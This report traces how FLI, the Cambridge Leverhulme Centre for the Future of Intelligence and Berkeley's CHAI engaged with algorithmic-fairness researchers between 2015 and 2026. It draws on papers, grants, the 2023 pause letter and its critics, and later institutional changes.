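Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 576 people to rate the fairness of using ten kinds of information collected by COMPAS, a commercial program that judges in Broward County, Florida, used to help decide which defendants to release on bail. The survey illustrated the kinds of information with sample questions such as "Do you think that a hungry person has a right to steal?"

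About 95% of respondents thought it fair to use a defendant's current charges, but most judged five of the ten kinds of information unfair to use. The team also asked about eight properties of the information, such as whether it was relevant, reliable or private, and whether the defendant had any choice about it. A simple model predicted about 88% of the fairness judgments from these answers. People seemed to reason similarly about right and wrong but to disagree about the facts, especially what causes crime.

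Relevance mattered most, and the two properties connected with discrimination made no significant difference. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that researchers should study other kinds of unfairness too. That is reasonable, but the survey covered only one program, and none of the ten kinds of information was race or gender itself. Discrimination is also no less harmful to a defendant when bystanders don't think of it. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) still cites the survey.

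*Blind Justice*, which Weller and Gummadi wrote with Michael Veale and others, addresses a practical obstacle to checking whether a lender treats racial groups equally. A regulator needs to know applicants' race to check this, but applicants may not want to reveal it and the law may restrict the lender from collecting it.

Their solution splits the code for each applicant's race into two numbers. Suppose the code is 1. The applicant's computer picks a random number between 0 and 99, say 37, and sends it to the regulator. It sends 64 to the lender. The numbers add up to 101, and dropping the hundred leaves 1, but neither number alone reveals the code. The lender and regulator can then calculate with their separate numbers and learn whether the model is fair without learning anyone's race.

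The method took less than a second to check a model on each of five real data sets. Training a fair model took between one minute and almost two hours on a laptop. Training worked less well on the COMPAS data, which had seven sensitive attributes to protect at once. There the model tended to give everyone the unfavourable result. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll had shown in Montreal how to prove that an organisation applied the same rule to everybody. *Blind Justice* adds a way to test whether the rule is fair, at least by a chosen definition.

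### The roadmap for the Nuffield Foundation

CFI also studied fairness without Weller. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, had set up the Ada Lovelace Institute to make data and AI "work for people and society", and commissioned CFI to help with the new institute's strategy. This work produced *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (2019), a research roadmap by Jess Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova, Kanta Dihal and Stephen Cave.

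Many organisations had by then published lists of principles for AI, including FLI's Asilomar principles. Whittlestone and colleagues thought such lists had done nearly all they could. People can agree on a word and mean different things by it. As the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence explains on its page about the roadmap, "bias" has one meaning for engineers and another in the courts, and fairness has several definitions. Principles also conflict when people apply them. Whittlestone and colleagues wanted researchers to identify these conflicts and work out how to resolve them, because a list that endorses two conflicting values doesn't help someone choose between them.

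Weller's papers contain examples of two kinds of tension, one that calls for a choice between values and one that calls for better technology. In the artificial data, equal acceptance lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points, and a lender would have to decide whether it was worth that loss. Checking for discrimination conflicts with privacy, but encryption removes much of that conflict.

The roadmap is good evidence that CFI as an institution took fairness seriously, since its director and four colleagues wrote it under the centre's name. It is weaker evidence of contact with fairness scholars, because all five worked at CFI and none had organised the early FAT/ML workshops.

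### The argument over near-term and long-term research

A month before the roadmap came out, Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published their two-page case for connecting research on present and future AI. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the new journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* had invited them to write it. Baum (2018) had already tried to reconcile the two sides in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calling them "presentists" and "futurists" and arguing that their dispute was a poor use of attention. Baum thought the more important division was between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society.

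Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that there were two sets of issues and argued for building links between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the division itself. They agreed that researchers have different priorities, but thought "near-term" and "long-term" described those differences badly because people use the terms inconsistently. Carina Prunkl worked at FHI and Whittlestone had been lead author of CFI's roadmap, so the objection came from within the same network.

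Suppose biased credit models deny mortgages to one group for thirty years, and its members end up owning far fewer homes. A near-term technology would then have caused a harm that took decades to develop. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020), which summarises the paper, lists race relations and the balance of power among the long-term effects. Someone who studies discrimination may therefore care as much about the distant future as someone who studies superintelligence.

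Prunkl and Whittlestone replaced the single division with four dimensions. In their summary, they mention timescale, the capabilities of the AI, and deeper disagreements about values and facts. Separating these makes it easier to see what two researchers disagree about. For example, one may doubt that superhuman AI is possible, while another expects it but thinks present victims have a stronger claim to help. Evidence might change the first person's mind but probably not the second's.

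A defender of the old labels could reply that they are crude but describe how money gets divided. FLI used nearly the same distinction to decide what to fund in 2018. Better vocabulary would not have changed its budget, although it might have made FLI explain more precisely what it was not funding. The later *Bridging the gap* proposed cooperating without settling the argument, through an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for people supporting the same policy for different reasons.

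### CHAI and the cost of stricter standards

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) is CHAI's clearest joint research with a fairness scholar. It was presented in January 2019 at the second FAccT conference, then called FAT*. Smitha Milli, one of the students CHAI had profiled, wrote it with John Miller, Anca Dragan and Moritz Hardt. Dragan was one of CHAI's eight founding investigators. Hardt had co-organised the first FAT/ML workshop and had since moved to Berkeley, where Miller was also based.

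Milli and colleagues studied what happens when people change their behaviour to get a better score. Someone might open extra credit accounts, for example, to raise their score with a lender. If this does not make the person more likely to repay, the lender may protect itself by demanding a higher score. Earlier researchers had developed methods for finding the best standard for the lender. Milli and colleagues criticised this work, including a method Hardt had helped to design, for ignoring the applicants.

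They measured the applicants' side with a quantity called the social burden. This is the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to pay to get it:

Social burden = E[min *c*(*x*, *x*′) | *y* = 1].

Here *x* describes a person as they are, *x*′ is any description the model would accept, and *c* is the cost of changing *x* to *x*′. The condition *y* = 1 restricts the average to people who would repay. Anyone the model already accepts has a cost of zero.

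Suppose a loan is worth $1,000 to each applicant, and raising one's estimated chance of repaying by ten percentage points costs $500. If the lender accepts everyone with an estimate of at least 50%, people at 30% or above will pay to reach that level, and the lender will make many bad loans. If it raises the threshold to 70%, only people who started at 50% or above will pay to reach it, and these are exactly the people the lender wanted. But some reliable borrowers who would have qualified under the old threshold without paying anything now have to pay up to $1,000.

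The burden can also fall more heavily on one group. Suppose each group has four applicants who would all repay, but those in group B look slightly less reliable on paper.

| Group | Estimated chances of repaying | Average cost at a 50% threshold | Average cost at a 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 60%, 70%, 90% | $125 | $500 |
| B | 30%, 50%, 60%, 80% | $250 | $875 |
| Gap | | $125 | $375 |

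The stricter threshold triples the gap, although the lender never considers anyone's group. Milli and colleagues proved that the gap grows this way under fairly general assumptions about costs. They gave the example of an employer who treats grammatical mistakes in an application as a sign of carelessness. A careful applicant who is a non-native speaker will look worse than an equally careful native speaker.

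A gap can appear even if the two groups have identical scores, because improving a score can cost one group more than the other. Wealthier people, for instance, can buy followers on social media, while others have to attract them. If improving a score costs group B *κ* times as much as it costs group A, the gap is *κ* − 1 times group A's burden. With the table's estimates for group A and a *κ* of 2, the gap would be $125 at the lower threshold and $500 at the higher one.

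Milli and colleagues then applied the theory to 301,536 American credit scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, as in the table. Raising the threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups at every cost level they tried, and the gap widened faster when they assumed that raising a score cost Black borrowers more.

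Milli and colleagues used real scores but had no data on what borrowers did or paid to raise them, so they assumed that each extra point cost the same amount. The experiment therefore shows that the unequal starting point exists, but not how large the harm is. They also assumed that people raise their scores only by gaming them. If a stricter standard led people to pay off debts and become safer borrowers, the burden might be worth it.

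They did not conclude that lenders should ignore gaming. An institution can choose a threshold between the most lenient and the strictest, depending on who would bear the burden. In disaster relief, for example, an aid agency has little money to waste on false claims, but the people who need help most may be least able to prove that they need it.

The paper also deals with a situation missing from CHAI's founding theory, involving many people and a model that serves a lender whose interests differ from theirs. The off-switch game has only one human, whose interests the robot shares. Dragan and Milli had worked on machines that learn from human behaviour, which was useful for studying people who change their behaviour because a machine is observing them. The paper connects two CHAI researchers to a founder of FAT/ML, but there is no sign that CHAI itself commissioned or paid for it. The acknowledgements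 mention only a National Science Foundation fellowship.

### FLI's 2018 grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), by contrast, limited its second round of grants to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people at every mental task. Its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) explained that AI safety had gained many new funders since 2015, but that many of them concentrated on fairly short-term issues. Applicants had to work on AGI directly or show that their project was "a necessary stepping stone" towards making it safe.

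In 2015, a project on present-day systems qualified for FLI funding if it was likely to be a first step towards long-term solutions. A fairness scholar could have made that case for research on testing a lender's model. FLI later required applicants to argue that safe AGI was impossible without their research, which would have been much harder. It still expected to spend about 30% of the money outside computer science, on subjects that included law, ethics and sociology, but projects in those subjects had to meet the same requirement.

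*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the ten grant winners. The largest grants, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe for research on governing AI and to Marcus Hutter for a mathematical study of how to control a superintelligence. Two of the winners, Stefano Ermon and Owain Evans, had also won grants in 2015. José Hernández-Orallo, who received $220,000, helped with the research for CFI's roadmap.

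None of the ten abstracts in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* is about discrimination or accountability in automated decisions. Josh Tenenbaum's project had "Fair Cooperation" in its title, but it was about how people and machines coordinate as a team. Dorsa Sadigh's project came closer, with a plan to learn the preferences of different kinds of people separately. This could help a minority whose wishes an average would hide, but the project's examples were robots and self-driving cars.

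FLI had a fair argument for its choice. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund had started with $27 million in 2017, more than thirteen times what FLI gave away in this round, so fairness scholars had better places to apply. But in its *2018 Annual Report* (2019), FLI took credit for getting leading AI companies and researchers to pledge not to build lethal autonomous weapons. It was willing to campaign on near-term dangers it considered large enough, and it did not choose discrimination as one of them.

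### Five kinds of engagement by the end of 2019

The grades below are rough, and "none known" means only that there is no public record of it.

| Kind of contact | FLI | CFI | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mention in an agenda | Slight: income gaps by race and gender in 2015 | Strong: the 2019 roadmap | Slight: conflicts between people's interests |
| A seat at an event | Some: guests such as Kate Crawford at Asilomar | Strong: the 2016 law symposium | None known |
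| A grant | None known | Some: money for Weller's research | None known |
| A post or affiliation | None known | Some: Weller's leadership of a project | None known |
| Joint research | None known | Strong: several papers with Gummadi's group | Some: one paper with Hardt |

FLI has no recorded joint research with fairness scholars, but this matters less than the other gaps in the record because FLI mainly funded other people's research. Its lack of grants to fairness scholars matters more. In 2015 the reason could have been that few of them applied, but in 2018 FLI deliberately wrote a call for proposals that excluded most of their work.

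CFI as an institution set up a project on trust and transparency, sponsored the law symposium and accepted the Nuffield commission, but Weller took up fairness on his own initiative and found his own collaborators, apparently before CFI was paying him. If he had left Cambridge in 2016, CFI would probably still have written the roadmap, but it might have had no joint papers with fairness scholars.

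At CHAI, the initiative seems to have come entirely from individuals. Dragan, Milli and Hardt worked at the same university and could have written their paper even if CHAI had never existed. CHAI may still have helped indirectly by giving Milli and Dragan a reason to think about how machines and people respond to each other.

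## The three institutions and fairness scholars, 2020 to 2026

By the start of the 2020s, FLI had made no known grant to a fairness scholar. In 2021 the computer programmer Vitalik Buterin gave it a donation so large that part of it serves as an endowment. According to FLI's *Finances*, Buterin is its largest donor by far and has no role in its decisions. The same year, FLI started a $25 million grant programme, which it describes as intended to reduce existential risk, so at first the new money went to the same priorities as the 2018 grants.

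### From volunteers to a staff of 40

The table compares FLI's first full year with two recent ones. The recent figures come from FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) and its audited *Financial Statements* for 2025.

| Year | Total spending | Grants | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.9 million | $2.6 million | $0.3 million |
| 2024 | $17.4 million | $8.4 million | $9.0 million |
| 2025 | $46.2 million | $26.7 million | $19.5 million |

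FLI's grants grew about tenfold in ten years, while its other spending grew about sixtyfold. Much of that other spending went toward influencing the public and governments. In 2025 FLI spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, more than its payroll of $5.0 million.

FLI listed 22 staff in its report for 2024 and 40 in *Our people* in 2026. More than half of the 40 work on policy. Richard Mallah, who volunteered for FLI in 2015 while working full-time elsewhere, is now its principal AI safety strategist. The board still consists of the five founders. They took no pay in 2015, but in 2025 FLI paid one board member a salary of $470,826 and one $333,185 in consulting fees.

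Almost all of FLI's income in 2025 came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related charity whose board includes FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre. FLI says the money comes from endowment-like funds, so Lightcone probably holds what remains of Buterin's gift. FLI refuses donations from AI companies, including one owned by Elon Musk, whose $10 million paid for FLI's first grants. It is therefore freer to choose its subjects than in 2015, when it had to work within Musk's conditions.

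### The call for a pause

On 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, FLI published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to force a pause if the companies did not quickly agree to one. FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Stuart Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several non-profits, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

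The signatories argued that companies were racing to build systems nobody could understand, predict or reliably control, and that unelected technology executives should not make such large decisions for everyone else.

A pause makes most sense as a way to stop companies from racing each other. Suppose two companies would each like to test a new model for another three months. Neither will wait alone, because the other would take its customers, but if both have to wait, neither loses anything to the other. FLI suspected that the companies would welcome a pause for this reason, and thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The companies and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules that independent auditors could enforce.

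The signatories also asked for new regulators, a system of audits and certificates, legal liability for harm, and watermarks to identify text and images made by AI. Several of these measures would help with fairness. An auditor could check whether a model makes more mistakes about one group than another, and liability would let a wrongly rejected borrower sue. But the letter doesn't use the words "discrimination" or "bias".

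The letter now has 31,810 signatures. Some early ones were false, including those of Yann LeCun and Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. FLI then started to verify new signatures.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The letter opened with the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". FLI cited twelve works in support, including books by Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark. It also cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by fairness scholars, published at the FAccT conference, the successor to FAT/ML.

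Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, did not want to support the letter and published a reply on 31 March. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes much of the reply. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks, which they had proposed themselves in 2021, but they had two main objections.

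The first objection was to the letter's language. They thought phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what AI systems can do and encouraged people to imagine a conscious being behind the text. Someone who believes this may trust the text too readily, and may blame the machine for harm that is the responsibility of the company that built it.

The second objection was about priorities. The four wanted people to worry about what AI companies were already doing, which they believed included exploiting workers, gathering power and making society less equal. According to a summary of the reply, the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

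The example of the made-up lender supports this objection. The lender's model, which is much harsher on group B, is far smaller than GPT-4 and already in use, and FLI had made clear that the pause would not affect products already on the market. Every AI company could therefore have observed the pause without helping any applicant in group B.

Mitchell made the point more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Mitchell also complained that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI suggested measuring the computation used in training, which would at least give regulators a number to check.

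Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work FLI had also cited, objected for a different reason. Dori-Hacohen had argued that existing AI could worsen existential threats by influencing decisions about nuclear war or climate change, without matching human intelligence. If so, people worried about human extinction also have reason to study the AI systems in use today.

### FLI's answer

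Tegmark told Reuters, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." This was a weak defence, because the sentence was about AI with "human-competitive intelligence", a phrase that Gebru and the others rejected. FLI could more safely have cited them for the claim that large language models carry serious risks.

FLI gave a better answer in its FAQs, which listed discrimination and bias first among the harms that AI already causes and called them deeply concerning. FLI had also supported measures against such harms, including the European Union's AI Act and an American government framework for managing AI's risks. It saw present and future dangers as problems that people could work on together.

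In response to the charge of hype, FLI accepted that it might be wrong to expect AGI soon, but said that if it was right, the effects on society would be profound. Even a one in ten chance of AGI arriving soon could give a reader good reason to prepare.

The two sides therefore agreed on more than they appeared to. They mainly disagreed about whether concern about future AI takes attention away from people AI is harming now. FLI could point out that the same audits and liability laws would deal with both present and future harms. Its critics could reply that politicians and journalists have limited time, and that FLI had chosen to lead with the one demand that did nothing about discrimination.

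Neither side offered data on this. The Future of Life Institute's press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed what had happened since March. The European Union had strengthened its draft law, Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks, and polls showed widespread public concern. ChatGPT had already made AI a major political subject, so the letter may have caused only some of these developments. The list also does not show whether discrimination received more attention or less.

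### Campaigns against present harms

In October 2023 FLI published another letter, jointly with Encode Justice, a youth network. They asked for three American policies, including licences for AI, to deal with "both present harms and emerging threats". Encode Justice started in 2020 as a campaign against a California proposal to replace cash bail with computerised risk scores, so fairness was its original subject. In 2024 FLI gave the organisation, by then called Encode, $250,000. This is the closest FLI is known to have come to funding work on fairness, although the money was for general costs and Encode is a campaigning group, not a research group.

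FLI launched its Campaign to Ban Deepfakes in January 2024. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, usually made with AI. FLI wanted everyone in the "supply chain" to be legally liable, including the companies that build the software and the people who use it. Gebru and the others had also wanted to hold the builders responsible. The campaign's partners included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Artist's Rights Alliance and the National Organization for Women.

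However, FLI also credits the campaign with helping to support SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, which the governor vetoed. A sceptic could conclude that FLI was using concern about deepfakes to recruit allies for its older cause. Or victims of deepfakes and people who fear advanced AI may simply share an interest in making companies liable.

FLI also encountered the problem of bias through its work on weapons. In April 2024 it took part in a conference in Freetown, Sierra Leone, where West African governments discussed the dangers of autonomous weapons, including biased training data. A weapon trained to recognise people mostly from pictures of one ethnic group might be more likely to attack the wrong person in another. FLI had campaigned against such weapons for years, so it was easier for it to take up bias in weapons than bias in credit scores.

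FLI made some smaller gestures towards the social side of AI in 2024. It gave ten researchers $15,000 each to study AI's effects on problems such as poverty and maternal mortality. More than 100 people had applied, most from the Global South. It also gave one of its annual awards to Batya Friedman, who developed ways to build ethical values into the design of technology and had written in the 1990s about bias in computer systems. The other winners were Steve Omohundro, for work on AI's technical risks, and the computer ethicist James Moor, who had been a guest in San Juan. FLI was publicly treating Friedman's research and Omohundro's as parts of one subject, though an award for past work involves little collaboration.

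### FLI's alliances in 2025 and 2026

FLI then looked for allies outside universities. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and until the public strongly supports it. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right.

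In March 2026 FLI published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which warned that companies might replace people in more and more roles and concentrate power in unaccountable institutions. That month Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on AI companion apps. They planned a form for reporting harm and a training course for crisis counsellors.

FLI's staff now includes a liaison officer for American religious groups and someone who builds coalitions with trade unions. None of the 40 job titles mentions civil rights or discrimination. FLI more than tripled its grant spending in 2025, but its accounts give only the total, so they do not show how much went to fairness research.

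FLI does much more about present harms than it did in 2019, but it works mostly with campaigners, unions and politicians. Its best-documented exchange with leading FAccT authors is still the argument over the pause letter, which the two sides conducted through public statements and the press.

### CFI's programmes and its place in Cambridge

CFI moved further towards the fairness scholars' subject. It now has five programmes:

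- AI: Futures and Responsibility
- AI: Trust and Society
- AI: Narrative and Justice
- Kinds of Intelligence
- Philosophy and Ethics of AI

Two of the names show how the centre's interests have grown. One adds society to the subject of Adrian Weller's early project, and the other adds justice to the subject of Stephen Cave's. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* also lists feminist AI and "AI-amplified injustice" among CFI's topics, along with consciousness and automated warfare.

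In November 2023 Cambridge placed CFI in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, with Cave as director. The institute also includes CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The university said it wanted to combine insights from history, politics, psychology and ethics with technical knowledge. CFI was thus working more closely with existential-risk researchers while giving more attention to injustice. Martin Rees of CSER spoke at the launch, according to CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023).

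The arrangement makes contact between the two kinds of research easier. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People*, the staff include Shahar Avin at CSER and Umang Bhatt, an assistant professor in trustworthy AI at the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. But researchers who share an institute may still never write anything together.

### The end of the Oxford partnership

CFI lost its Oxford partner during the same period, most likely because FHI, which had formed the Oxford spoke, closed on 16 April 2024. FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's philosophy faculty. Cambridge now lists only the spokes at Imperial College London and Berkeley.

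FHI had helped run CFI's only early project that was mainly about long-term safety. Without FHI, a larger share of CFI's work would be on other subjects even if nobody in Cambridge had changed their priorities. This makes it harder to tell how much of the shift towards justice was deliberate.

### A new executive director and the end of the founding grant

CFI's choice of a new executive director is clearer evidence of what it wanted. Rachel Adams held the post by mid-2026. Cave stayed on as academic director and became co-director of the wider institute, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*.

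Adams studies AI policy, human rights, gender and decolonisation, particularly in Africa. Adams wrote *The New Empire of AI*, a book on global inequality, and helped lead the drafting of the African Union's AI strategy, according to Globethics' *Rachel Adams*. Adams also founded the Global Center on AI Governance, which works on inclusive and equitable ways of using and regulating AI.

Adams is not one of the FAT/ML organisers, and this research concerns law and politics more than error rates. A computer scientist might ask whether a lender's model treats two groups of applicants equally, while someone who studies global inequality might also ask who owns the model, where its data came from and why people in poorer countries had no say in its design. Even so, an executive director has far more influence over a centre than a conference speaker does. CFI's engagement with the subject clearly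 grew, though probably more in law, politics and the humanities than in joint work with FAccT's computer scientists.

Funding this work may become harder. The Leverhulme Trust's ten-year grant would end in about October 2026 if it started when CFI opened, and it is unclear what will replace it. CFI is seeking donations from philanthropists and companies that share its aims. It also has university teaching posts and a master's programme, led by Claire Benn, which may provide a steadier income than a research grant.

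The source of funding could affect research on fairness. The Trust had no AI products to sell, whereas an AI company might be reluctant to fund a study of discrimination by its own systems. FLI avoids this problem by refusing money from such companies, but it has an endowment, and CFI does not appear to have one of similar size.

### CHAI, Russell and a new association

CHAI also has a large grant coming to an end, Open Philanthropy's 2021 renewal, which lasts until about 2026. Its annual amount was slightly more than a twentieth of what FLI spent in 2025.

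Russell advised FLI on the pause letter and in 2024 joined the panel for its first AI Safety Index, which assessed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and Zhipu AI. Russell concluded that none of them could give a quantitative guarantee of safety. The panel also found serious weaknesses in accountability and transparency, two of the three subjects in FAccT's name, but it was judging how companies manage their most advanced systems rather than how a particular product treats different groups.

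Russell also helped to found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to influence policy, promote research and build a community around both AI safety and AI ethics. In 2024, FLI gave the association $1.85 million for general support. This was the largest grant FLI highlighted that year, and about three-quarters of CHAI's annual support from Open Philanthropy.

An association with "safe" and "ethical" in its name is a natural place for safety researchers and fairness scholars to meet. Its mission is to make sure that AI systems are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically", but fairness scholars have reason to be wary of guarantees. Definitions of fairness can conflict, so someone has to choose which one to guarantee, and the people affected may disagree with the choice.

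The clearest change at CHAI is that Russell took part in wider efforts to regulate AI, which could bring contact with fairness scholars on policy. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan's 2018 paper with Moritz Hardt was closer engagement than Russell's work on the index or FLI's grant to the association.
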